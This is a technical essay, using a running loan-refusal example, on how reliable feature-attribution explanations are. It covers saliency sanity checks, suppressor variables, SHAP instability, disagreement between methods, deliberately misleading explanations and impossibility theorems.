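An older kind of test checks whether an explanation changes when the model does, which doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also compared heatmaps from networks trained on the true labels with heatmaps from networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can memorise but can't learn anything general from.

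The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, produced almost the same picture when the weights were random. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on the comparison. Randomising the top layers destroyed the match between signed attributions, but the absolute values still correlated and the outline of the bird remained visible. Someone judging by eye could easily mistake a heatmap from a randomised network for a good explanation.

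These results were influential, but later work weakened the case against Guided Backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the data. When pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, and their heatmaps looked different from those of a random network. Akhavan Rahnama adds that a partly randomised network may still extract useful information, so an unchanged explanation could be correct.

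Passing means little by itself, since a program that drew random heatmaps would pass too.

### Planted shortcuts

The lender's engineers would most like to know whether explanations can expose a model that relies on the wrong thing. XAI-Units includes a small test of this, in which Lee and colleagues pasted shapes onto textured backgrounds and trained networks to recognise the shapes. In the balanced dataset, every shape appeared equally often on every background. In the other, certain shapes tended to appear on certain backgrounds, so the background helped predict the shape.

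| Share of attribution inside the shape | Convolutional network, balanced | Convolutional network, shortcut | Vision transformer, balanced | Vision transformer, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 94% | 52% | 71% | 58% |
| Gradient × input | 96% | 50% | 71% | 58% |
| Integrated Gradients | 95% | 53% | 68% | 49% |

All three methods gave more weight to the background when it became useful. The shift was large enough to notice for the convolutional network, which builds up its answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels, but much smaller for the vision transformer, which can relate distant patches from the start. An engineer usually has no version of the network trained without the shortcut for comparison, and would struggle to tell whether 65% indicated a problem.

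The test also can't grade the methods precisely, because nobody knows how much each network really relied on the background.

Explanation methods can also raise false alarms. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a controlled study in which the methods mostly highlighted visually striking parts of an image, whether those parts carried information about the answer, were a nuisance, or had never appeared in training. Explanations have helped researchers find a real shortcut, a watermark in the images, but a highlighted watermark is only a reason to investigate. Removing it and checking whether the predictions change would be better evidence.

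### A feature that helps without being informative

Ground truths can conflict even for a model that is simple and perfectly accurate. Let the target be a signal $z$ that is 1 or −1, and let $\eta$ be noise that is also 1 or −1, independently of the signal. The model sees

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

The model $x_1 - x_2$ always equals $z$, so it never makes a mistake. On its own, $x_2$ contains no information about the target. It helps only because subtracting it removes the noise from $x_1$. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

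Take a case in which the signal is 1 and the noise is −1. The input is (0, −1) and the output is 1.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Occlusion, Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, with a baseline of zero | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values, with absent features filled in to fit the features present | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Covariance of each feature with the output | 1 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients attributes all the importance to the feature that carries no information about the target (the suppressor). *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a more general version of this example. The gradient, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals all gave the suppressor some importance. Its weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature, so looking only at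 the top-ranked features doesn't filter it out. Covariance with the output was one of the few approaches that gave the suppressor no importance.

*EXACT* (2024) describes the same effect in images. In its benchmark, networks distinguish T-shaped from L-shaped blocks in smoothed noise, which turns some pixels outside the shapes into suppressors. Explanation methods highlighted those pixels and scored worse as a result.

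#### Should the suppressor get importance?

Haufe and colleagues argue that a method should rate a feature as important only if it has a statistical link to the target, because people who read "this feature is important" conclude that the two are related. Otherwise, a doctor might reject a sound model for relying on age, when the model only uses age to correct a blood pressure reading. An auditor might see weight on a protected attribute such as sex and conclude that the model discriminates, when it is removing that attribute's influence from another feature.

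They add that readable models have the same problem, because the weight of −1 on $x_2$ is visible but just as easy to misread. Deletion tests have it too, because removing $x_2$ does make the predictions worse.

People who define correctness by the model say yes, because $x_1 - x_2$ contains $x_2$. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the use, and that a refused loan applicant needs an explanation that is true to the model. They trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by two kinds of Shapley values. The first kind fills in absent features without regard to those present, and the second fills them in with values that are realistic given those present. Setting the top-ranked features to their averages lowered the predicted risk much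 faster with the first kind. This result is close to guaranteed, because in a linear model the first kind of Shapley value is exactly the amount by which averaging a feature lowers the log-odds.

The other half of their argument is more persuasive. With realistic filling, a feature the model never uses can get credit because it correlates with one the model does use. In a model of mortality, body mass index got credit although it wasn't an input. That would be a serious error in a refusal letter. But when Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, realistic filling recovered more of the 40, since related genes shared the credit. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) is less even-handed and defends the first kind on causal grounds.

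Neither kind meets the standard of Haufe and colleagues, because both assign importance to the suppressor in the table above. An explanation can therefore be "true to the data" in Chen and colleagues' sense and still fail that standard.

I think much of the dispute is about what it means to change $x_2$. A change in the noise itself would also change $x_1$ and leave the output the same, whereas a clerk's typo in $x_2$ alone would change the output. An American refusal notice has to describe the factors the lender actually scored, so it should reflect what the model used and may have to name a suppressor. But it shouldn't suggest that the suppressor causes default, and a researcher looking for causes of default shouldn't start with one.

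#### Removing the suppressor's influence

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how a suppressor can produce bad advice. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test, and the reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise}$$

where $C$ is grams of carbohydrate and $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes. Ignoring the noise, a reading of 129 fits a diabetic who ate 10 grams and also a healthy person who ate 110. A good model therefore lowers the probability of diabetes when breakfast was large, and ordinary Shapley values show carbohydrates counting against diabetes. A reader could conclude that a big breakfast protects people.

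Their remedy changes how Shapley values treat the other features. They calculate what breakfast adds as if someone had set glucose to 129 from outside, rather than observed it at 129. Setting glucose this way cuts its link to both breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrates get no importance. But the user has to know which variables cause which, and generally can't learn that from data alone.

Checking each feature's relationship with the target separately requires no causal knowledge, and it correctly assigns no importance to the suppressor. But Martin and Haufe warn that it misses features that matter only in combination. For example, if the target is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, neither coin alone is related to the target.

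A lender can still use this check to find features to investigate. If a feature gets a large attribution but has no correlation with default in past loans, it may be a suppressor, it may predict default only in combination with other features, or the model may have picked up an accidental pattern. The engineers would need to find out which before anyone described the feature as a sign of risk.

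## Repeated runs, retrained models and conflicting methods

A lender that explains the same loan refusal twice may get two different lists of reasons. The list can also change if the applicant's data change slightly, or if the lender switches to an equally accurate model or another explanation method.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem of different methods giving conflicting accounts of the same prediction by the same model. They interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method on a prediction and 21 had run into disagreements. The researchers recruited participants through groups and mailing lists for explainable machine learning, so both figures are probably higher than among data scientists in general.

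All but one of the interviewees said that the raw numbers from different methods can't be compared directly. They considered methods to disagree when the methods gave different top features (21 people), opposite signs (19), a different order among the top features (18), or a different order for two features the interviewee cared about, such as salary and credit score (16).

### Comparing two lists of reasons

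Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\mathrm{FA}(E_a, E_b, k) = \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(E_a) \cap \mathrm{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Suppose two explanations of a refusal have these top three features, with a plus sign for features that raised the risk score:

| Rank | Explanation A | Explanation B |
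|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loan size (+) | Missed payments (+) |
| 2 | Missed payments (+) | Loan size (+) |
| 3 | Income (−) | Years in job (−) |

The two explanations share two of three features, so feature agreement is 2/3. Sign agreement, which also requires matching signs, is 2/3 too. Rank agreement requires shared features to be in the same position and is 0. Signed rank agreement requires the same position and sign, so it is also 0. The other two measures, pairwise rank agreement and rank correlation, use features the reader picks. The explanations rank loan size and missed payments in opposite orders, so if the reader picks those two, pairwise rank agreement is 0 and rank correlation is −1.

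Refusal letters based on the two explanations would share two-thirds of their reasons if they listed them in no particular order, but would give different reasons if each named only the main one.

### Rerunning SHAP

SHAP's background data are usually a sample of past cases, so drawing a new sample can change the explanation. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They kept the trained model fixed, drew five background samples of 100 rows each (a common size in SHAP's own tutorials), and compared all ten pairs of runs for every person in the test data.

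These are their results for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data:

| Dataset | Pairs of runs with different top features | People whose top feature changed in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit (988 people) | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes (392 people) | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit (45,000 people) | 42.9% | 67.7% |

The distance between the two sets of attributions was usually small, even when the order of the features changed. Features with nearly equal attributions can swap places after a slight change. The order could change even for high-confidence predictions. One German Credit applicant had a predicted 94% chance of being a bad risk, and two runs gave top-three lists with no feature in common.

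The loan model $3x_1 + x_1x_2$ shows why a larger sample helps. Suppose half the past applicants asked for the same loan as our applicant at (1, 2) but missed no payments, and the other half asked for a loan half the size and missed two payments, as our applicant did. Computed over all past applicants, the Shapley values are 1.25 for loan size and 1 for missed payments, so loan size ranks first. If a sample includes too many people who missed no payments, missed payments rank first. This happens in about 34% of samples of 25 rows and 14% of samples of 100, but almost never with 1,600.

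Real data behave similarly. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed in 49% of pairs with 100 background rows and in 19% with 1,600. Using all the training rows reduced this to about zero on the diabetes data, but 9–13% of pairs still differed on German Credit. German Credit's 16 features have 65,536 subsets, and the software tried at most 1,024 of them, so the remaining variation probably came from the choice of subsets.

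This is sampling noise, and more computation reduces it. In one case, explaining predictions for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person. A lender that sends a few hundred refusals a day could use larger samples. For decision trees, TreeSHAP avoids sampling subsets, although its results still depend on the choice of background data.

Two fixes that need less computation hide the problem. Setting a fixed random seed makes every run identical, but the explanation still depends on which sample the seed picks. Replacing the background data with a few cluster centres also makes runs more consistent, but it can change which features rank highest. Hwang and colleagues tested this with a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. With cluster centres, the top three features differed from those based on all the training data in 89% of comparisons,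 compared with 6% for ordinary random samples.

### Slightly different inputs

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) to measure how much explanations move when something minor changes:

$$\mathrm{ERI} = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta}$$

Here $\Delta$, the drift, is the average distance between the explanations before and after the change. A score of 1 means the explanation does not change. The index has versions for random noise in the input, redundant features, successive versions of a model during training, shifts in the data, and consecutive points in a time series. Unlike maximum sensitivity, which uses the largest change, the index uses the average.

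They tested explanation methods on brain recordings, phone-sensor data, Norwegian electricity demand and small photographs. With noise added to the input, the drifts on the first three were:

| Method | Brain recordings | Phone sensors | Electricity demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| SHAP | 0.949 | 0.755 | 0.977 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| Random attributions | 7.066 | 32.556 | 6.356 |

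A drift of 0.997 gives an ERI of about 0.5. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability failures are widespread among popular methods, but their numbers need caution. For the phone data, their results table gives SHAP a drift of −0.2885 between training checkpoints, but drift is an average distance and cannot be negative. The best-scoring method, MCIR, is their own, and its drift is zero by construction. On photographs, Integrated Gradients had an ERI of 0.99 under noise.

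The index also depends on the units of the model's output. In the loan example, raising both features by 0.1 changes the gradient by 0.14, which gives an ERI of 0.88. If the lender multiplies all its risk scores by 100, the same step gives an ERI of 0.07, although the features keep the same order and relative importance.

Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation gets a perfect score, as it does with maximum sensitivity. In their test of stability over time, the gradient multiplied by the input scored only 0.21, yet the features it ranked highest accounted for 87% of the variation in the outcome.

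A changed explanation may be correct if the model's score also changed or the applicant crossed a threshold in a decision tree. If the model behaves almost identically around both inputs but the explanation changes a lot, the lender should suspect noise or a fault.

Redundant features can change the ranking of reasons by splitting an attribution between them. Suppose income has an attribution of 3 and loan size has 2. If the lender adds monthly income beside annual income and the retrained model uses both equally, each may get 1.5, and loan size becomes the top reason. Adding together the attributions of columns that measure the same thing solves this.

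### Equally accurate models

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP explanations from different models that made the same predictions. Across 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5 in 35.4% of cases. Explanations from two tree-based models tended to agree much more than those from a tree-based model and a linear one. The comparisons reuse the same datasets, so they provide far fewer than 93,510 independent pieces of evidence.

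Neither explanation has to be wrong. Suppose again that all past applicants were at (1, 2) or (0.5, 0). With (0.5, 0) as the baseline, three models that give every past applicant the same score have very different Shapley values:

| Model | Score at (1, 2) | Score at (0.5, 0) | Shapley values at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3x_1 + x_1x_2$ | 5 | 1.5 | (2, 1.5) |
| $7x_1 - 2$ | 5 | 1.5 | (3.5, 0) |
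| $1.5 + 1.75x_2$ | 5 | 1.5 | (0, 3.5) |

The models are interchangeable only for people like the past applicants. Someone who asks to borrow a full year's income and has missed no payments scores 3, 5 and 1.5 under the three models, so only the second model refuses them. More computation can't make these explanations agree, because they correctly describe different models. Data on more varied applicants could show which model is best.

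Thackshanaramana also offers a proof that the gap between tree-based and linear models persists with unlimited data if the true relationship contains an interaction. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times its difference from the average, regardless of the other features' values. A tree can make one feature's effect depend on another. The theorem also states that the gap disappears when there are no interactions. This seems too strong, because a tree can also follow a curve in a single feature, which a linear model can't.

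Retraining a model can also change its explanations. Hwang and colleagues found that on their two smaller datasets, retraining with a new random seed generally changed SHAP's output more than drawing new background data did. On the two larger datasets, the background data mattered more. A lender should therefore archive the exact model used for each refusal, because if an applicant appeals, an explanation computed from a retrained model could give the wrong reasons.

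### Different methods

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. They used data on criminal defendants and loan applicants, as well as news articles and photographs. For methods that rely on sampling, they used either enough samples that adding more made no significant difference or far more samples than usual, so sampling noise can't explain most of the conflicts between methods.

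When the methods explained a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for at least several people. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.273, and Kernel SHAP's was 0.113. On photographs, the correlation between LIME and Kernel SHAP was 0.898 when they explained large patches, but the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 when they explained single pixels.

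Some of these scores are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. The defendants' data had seven features, and the main comparison used the top five. Two random top-five lists from seven features share 71% of their features on average, but have the same feature in only 14% of positions. Krishna and colleagues count feature agreement below 0.75 as a real disagreement, a threshold barely above the 0.71 expected by chance. They also found that feature agreement was higher than rank agreement, but random lists would show the same pattern.

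The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and the gradient multiplied by the input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs agreed only weakly. The second pair multiplies each slope by the feature's value or its change from the baseline, and this multiplication reversed the ranking in the earlier linear example. The pairs disagree because they measure different things, not because either is wrong.

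#### How practitioners choose

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. When Kernel SHAP was one of the options, people chose it 66.7% of the time. They chose the gradient multiplied by the input only 7.0% of the time. About a third of the reasons people gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that an explanation better matched their intuition.

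Relying on intuition is risky when looking for faults, because the less plausible explanation may be the faithful one, as with the heart traces.

Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work and described how they resolved them. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear approach, and two measured faithfulness. The first two groups make up 86% of the fourteen, but that is only 12 people.

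### Tracing a conflict to its cause

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between feature attributions to five choices and propose a ten-item checklist so that researchers report such choices with their results.

| Choice | What it settles | Methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | SHAP |
| Reference | What the input is compared with | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
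| Path | The route from the baseline to the input | Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby | LIME, occlusion |
| Conservation rule | What a network's layers pass backwards | LRP, DeepLIFT |

The lender can use the same list to investigate a conflict, starting with the causes that are cheapest to rule out:

1. Check that both explanations use the same model version, applicant and output, and that the software passes the linear test described earlier. A mismatch here is an error, whether in the settings or the code.
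2. Rerun each method with several random seeds and increase the sample size until the top features stop changing. Any conflict that disappears was sampling noise.
3. Write down the five choices for each method and match the ones that both methods share, such as the baseline. In the loan example, this is enough to make Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree.
4. If the conflict remains, decide which quantity the reader needs, and check it directly on the model. To learn whether one fewer missed payment would have changed the decision, the lender can simply run the model with one fewer.

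Picking the method with the best faithfulness score doesn't avoid the fourth step, because faithfulness metrics also conflict. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* warns that the number of available metrics "leaves an end user unclear on how to proceed".

### Explanations built to mislead

In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest lender could get harmless-looking explanations from LIME and SHAP for a model that relies on a protected feature such as race. Both methods test a model on altered inputs, many of which look unlike real people, so the lender can add a detector for them. The model then discriminates against real applicants but applies a harmless rule to any input flagged as altered, and the explanation mostly describes that rule.

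SHAP is harder to fool completely because its attributions must add up to the real applicant's score. Suppose a model has ten features, the applicant's sex adds one point to the score relative to the average, and the detector catches every mixture of the applicant's data with someone else's. Shapley values then split that point equally among the ten features, so sex still gets 0.1 but no longer stands out.

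One answer is to use altered inputs that resemble real people, which are harder to detect. But filling in realistic values can credit features the model doesn't use, as in the mortality example from Chen and colleagues. It also doesn't stop every form of manipulation. In 2023, Laberge and colleagues showed that someone can make SHAP understate the importance of a protected feature by choosing the background sample, without changing the model.

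A regulator should therefore choose the background data itself. It can also take real applications, change only the recorded sex, and compare the model's scores. The altered records still look like real applications, so the detector is less likely to flag them. This test misses discrimination through other features that correlate with sex, so the regulator would also need to compare outcomes between groups.

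### Quality gaps between groups

Explanations can also be less accurate for some groups without anyone intending it. Balagopalan and colleagues reported in *The Road to Explainability Is Paved with Bias* (2022) that simplified explanations matched a model's outputs significantly better for some demographic groups than for others.

An overall average can hide a gap between groups. If an explanation matches the model's decision for 98% of 900 people in one group and 68% of 100 people in another, it matches for 95% overall. A simple model fitted to everyone tends to follow the larger group, because that reduces the total error most.

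The lender should calculate faithfulness and stability across reruns separately for each group. Estimates for small groups are noisier, so they need particular care. The lender also needs to know who belongs to which group, and it may not have that information.

### Averaging explanations and reporting agreement

Averaging several SHAP runs on the same model is a sound way to reduce noise. If the software evaluates every subset of features, averaging five runs with 100 background rows each gives the same result as one run with all 500 rows.

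Averaging different methods is harder to justify. In the loan example, the gradient is (5, 1) and the Shapley values with a baseline of (1, 0) are (0, 2). Their average, (2.5, 1.5), is neither a slope nor a share of the score. Averaging ranks avoids the mismatch in units, but it gives too much weight to similar methods when several are included. For example, including Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the gradient multiplied by the input would count closely related calculations three times.

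The average of several models' Shapley values correctly explains a model that averages their scores, which may not be the model someone wants to explain. For the three equally accurate loan models, the average values are about (1.83, 1.67). They belong in a refusal letter only if the lender uses the averaged score to make its decisions.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that explanation methods agree more, which lets the developer control how much they disagree. Training this way could help if it produces a simpler model with similar accuracy. But it changes the model that makes the decisions, and agreement still wouldn't show that the explanations are right. In the earlier suppressor example, three methods agreed exactly and all credited the uninformative feature.

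An agreement score is more useful as a warning, provided the lender reports the measure, the number of top features and the score that random lists would get. Low agreement between reruns is a good reason to delay a refusal letter. Hwang and colleagues suggest reporting the features that appear in the top three in at least four of five runs, though the cut-off is only an illustration. The median German Credit applicant had three such features. The applicant with the 94% predicted risk had none, so the lender would need larger samples before naming any main reason for that refusal.

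## Mathematical limits on what explanations can show

Larger samples make SHAP's lists of reasons more stable, but even a perfectly computed explanation can lack the information people want. Three sets of theorems describe when this happens. They all assume error-free software, so better code can't remove these limits.

### One model, many neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods all replace the model around one input with a linear function. The methods differ in which altered inputs they consider (the neighbourhood) and in how they measure the mismatch (the loss). In symbols, each method finds

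$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

where $x_0$ is the input, $\xi$ is a random change drawn from the neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}$, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of linear functions.

| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear function must match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Input plus vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
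| SmoothGrad | Input plus noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | Input plus noise | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | Input multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | Input multiplied by a number just below 1 | Slopes |
| LIME and Kernel SHAP | Random sets of features switched off, weighted differently by each method | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature singled out at a time | Outputs |

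The loan model $3x_1 + x_1x_2$ shows why the neighbourhood matters. At (1, 2), the gradient (5, 1) gives the linear function $5x_1 + x_2 - 2$. Dividing each of the Shapley values (4, 1) by its feature's distance from the zero baseline gives $4x_1 + 0.5x_2$.

| Input | Model's score | Gradient's prediction | Shapley values' prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 2.1) | 5.61 | 5.60 | 5.45 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −2 | 0 |

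The gradient fits the model better near the applicant, while the Shapley values fit it better at the baseline. Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem generalises this. Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the smallest worst-case error, over all inputs, that any function in $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve when approximating the model $f$. However well an explanation from $\mathcal{G}$ fits its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$.

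The explanation is one of the functions in $\mathcal{G}$, so its worst error can't be smaller than the smallest worst error that any function in $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve. The result holds for any neighbourhood that includes the input where the explanation's worst error occurs. For loans of up to two years' income and up to four missed payments, every linear explanation of the loan model is wrong by at least 2 points somewhere. If a model is itself linear, $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere.

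The theorem shows that "the best explanation" has no meaning until someone picks a neighbourhood, and it accounts for much of the disagreement between methods. However, the bad neighbourhood may not contain anyone the lender cares about. The theorem also doesn't cover Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT or Guided Backpropagation, which don't fit the framework.

Han and colleagues also tested the methods on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from World Health Organization data. They altered the features that each method rated least important, which should barely change the prediction if the method is good. The gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added noise to the features, and the other methods did best when they replaced the features with zero. This fits what Picard and colleagues proved for linear models.

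Han and colleagues propose a check called model recovery for choosing between methods. If the model is simple enough to belong to $\mathcal{G}$, the explanation should be able to reproduce it. For continuous data, this check favours the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, which return a linear model's weights, over methods that return each weight multiplied by its input. For binary data, it favours LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion. None of the eight methods suits other discrete data, such as a count of missed payments.

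Switching features on and off can miss a lot in continuous data. For example, the function $\sin(\pi x)$ is 0 at $x = 1$ and is still 0 when $x$ is set to zero, so occlusion gives $x$ no importance even though the slope at $x = 1$ is steep.

The check is less persuasive as a general rule because people don't always need the weights. A lender that has to say how much each factor added to a score needs the factor's weight multiplied by its change from the baseline, and a method that returns this isn't unfaithful. The advice also doesn't help much with decision trees, whose gradients are zero almost everywhere.

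### When attributions do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers attempts to answer questions about a model using only its feature attributions. One such question is whether a loan applicant's score would fall if they asked for a slightly smaller loan.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the right total, and linear if its attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of its attributions for each model.

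Any rule for turning attributions into a yes or no has a sensitivity, the chance that it correctly answers yes, and a specificity, the chance that it correctly answers no. Both are worst cases, taken over all the models for which that answer is right. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the attributions and says yes at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which reaches this limit. So in the worst case, no rule based on the attributions does better than guessing.

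The class of possible models has to be moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. The idea of the proof is that a flexible model can behave in one way near the applicant and then do whatever is needed farther away to produce the required attributions. Two models that use only loan size, $x$, show how. For a baseline of 0 and an applicant at 1:

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.9 | Score at 1 | Attribution at 1 |
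|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $4x$ | 0 | 3.6 | 4 | 4 |
| B: $8x$ up to 0.75, then $12 - 8x$ | 0 | 4.8 | 4 | 4 |

A slightly smaller loan lowers the score under A and raises it under B. Every complete method attributes 4 to loan size under both models, so nobody can tell from the attribution which one the lender uses. An applicant who reads "loan size raised your score by 4" and asks for a slightly smaller loan would do worse under B.

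The gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Its value at 1 is 4 for A and −8 for B, which correctly describes the effect of a tiny change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can succeed at such very local questions. It is less useful for larger changes. Under B, the negative slope suggests that a smaller loan is worse, but a loan of 0.4 scores only 3.2.

This theorem shows how little attributions that satisfy completeness and linearity can reveal in the worst case. It doesn't show that SHAP does no better than guessing on any particular trained network. People often summarise the theorem too broadly. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but completeness and linearity are compatible, since SHAP satisfies both.

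Sarpong and Commey's description is closer to the result in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. ("Complete" here describes the ranking, not whether attributions add up.) The proof requires only that some equally good models rank features differently, like the three loan models that gave every past applicant the same score. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when the lender switches models, so it can't be stable.

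One response is to give up completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls it "overly restrictive" and keeps only linearity. It starts with functions that are 1 inside a region and 0 outside, chooses attributions for those, and adds these attributions up to explain more complicated models. Such methods can fall outside the conditions of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, but that alone doesn't show that they answer questions any better.

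### What remains possible after an explanation

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) sets a lower standard. An explanation only has to narrow down what the model might predict for other inputs, without having to answer any particular question.

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all models that the recipient considers possible. Once the applicant at $x_0$ learns their score, the models left are

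$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

After receiving the explanation $\mathcal{E}(f, x_0)$, the applicant can also exclude every model that would have produced a different one:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}$$

Suppose we draw some other inputs at random. The explanation is informative if there is a positive probability that some model in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ gives a list of predictions for those inputs that no model in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ gives. Otherwise, the explanation is uninformative.

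An explanation that only repeats the score is perfectly faithful but uninformative, because it rules out no model that gives that score. A zero gradient from a decision tree is a subtler example. It rules out trees that split exactly at the applicant's values, but this is uninformative because moving such a split very slightly leaves the predictions for a random sample unchanged.

#### Two models with the same gradient

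Suppose the applicant's missed payments stay at two, so the loan model becomes $f(x) = 5x$, where $x$ is loan size. At $x = 1$ the score is 5 and the slope is 5. Another model,

$$g(x) = 5x + 100(x - 1)^2$$

also has a score of 5 and a slope of 5 at that point, because the added term and its slope are both zero there. Everywhere else the two models differ. For a loan of 0.8, $f$ gives a score of 4, which the lender accepts, and $g$ gives 8. The gradient can't tell the applicant which of these to expect.

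Now suppose the lender can guarantee that the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is never more than 10 in either direction. That excludes $g$, whose curvature is 200. For every model that remains, the score must satisfy

$$\bigl|\text{score}(x) - 5x\bigr| \le \tfrac{10}{2}(x - 1)^2$$

A loan of 0.7 must therefore score between 3.05 and 3.95, so the lender would approve it. The lender would likewise approve any loan between about 0.28 and 0.72. A loan of 0.8 scores between 3.8 and 4.2, so we can't tell whether the lender would approve it. Without the gradient, we couldn't determine any of these decisions from the curvature limit, because the score could be 5 for every loan size.

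Limiting only the slope doesn't ensure that the gradient affects predictions nearby. For any finite sample of other applications, someone can draw a circle around the applicant small enough to exclude them all, then bend the model inside it to produce the required gradient without changing its predictions for the sample. The slope must change quickly inside the circle, but it doesn't have to be steep. With a curvature limit of 10, the slope can't fall from 5 to 0 over less than half a year's income, so the gradient must affect predictions nearby.

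#### Trees, anchors and counterfactuals

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for several methods, including anchors. An anchor is a rule such as "loan size above 0.9 and at least one missed payment". Its precision is the share of inputs fitting the rule that get the same decision as the applicant.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with limited slopes | Functions with limited slopes and curvature |
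| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with 100% precision | | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the closest | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with limited slopes, if the counterfactual's score is given |
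| Closest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions |

The two kinds that are always informative describe a whole region. For example, if the closest approved application is 0.2 away, the lender refuses every application closer than that. But most software finds counterfactuals with search shortcuts that aren't guaranteed to find the closest one, so users usually get the weaker kind.

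The proof for SHAP uses the fact that an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with that applicant. If features are continuous, other randomly drawn applicants almost never share a value with that applicant. A deep enough tree can therefore give each of them its own tiny leaf with any prediction, while adjusting its other predictions to keep the SHAP values the same.

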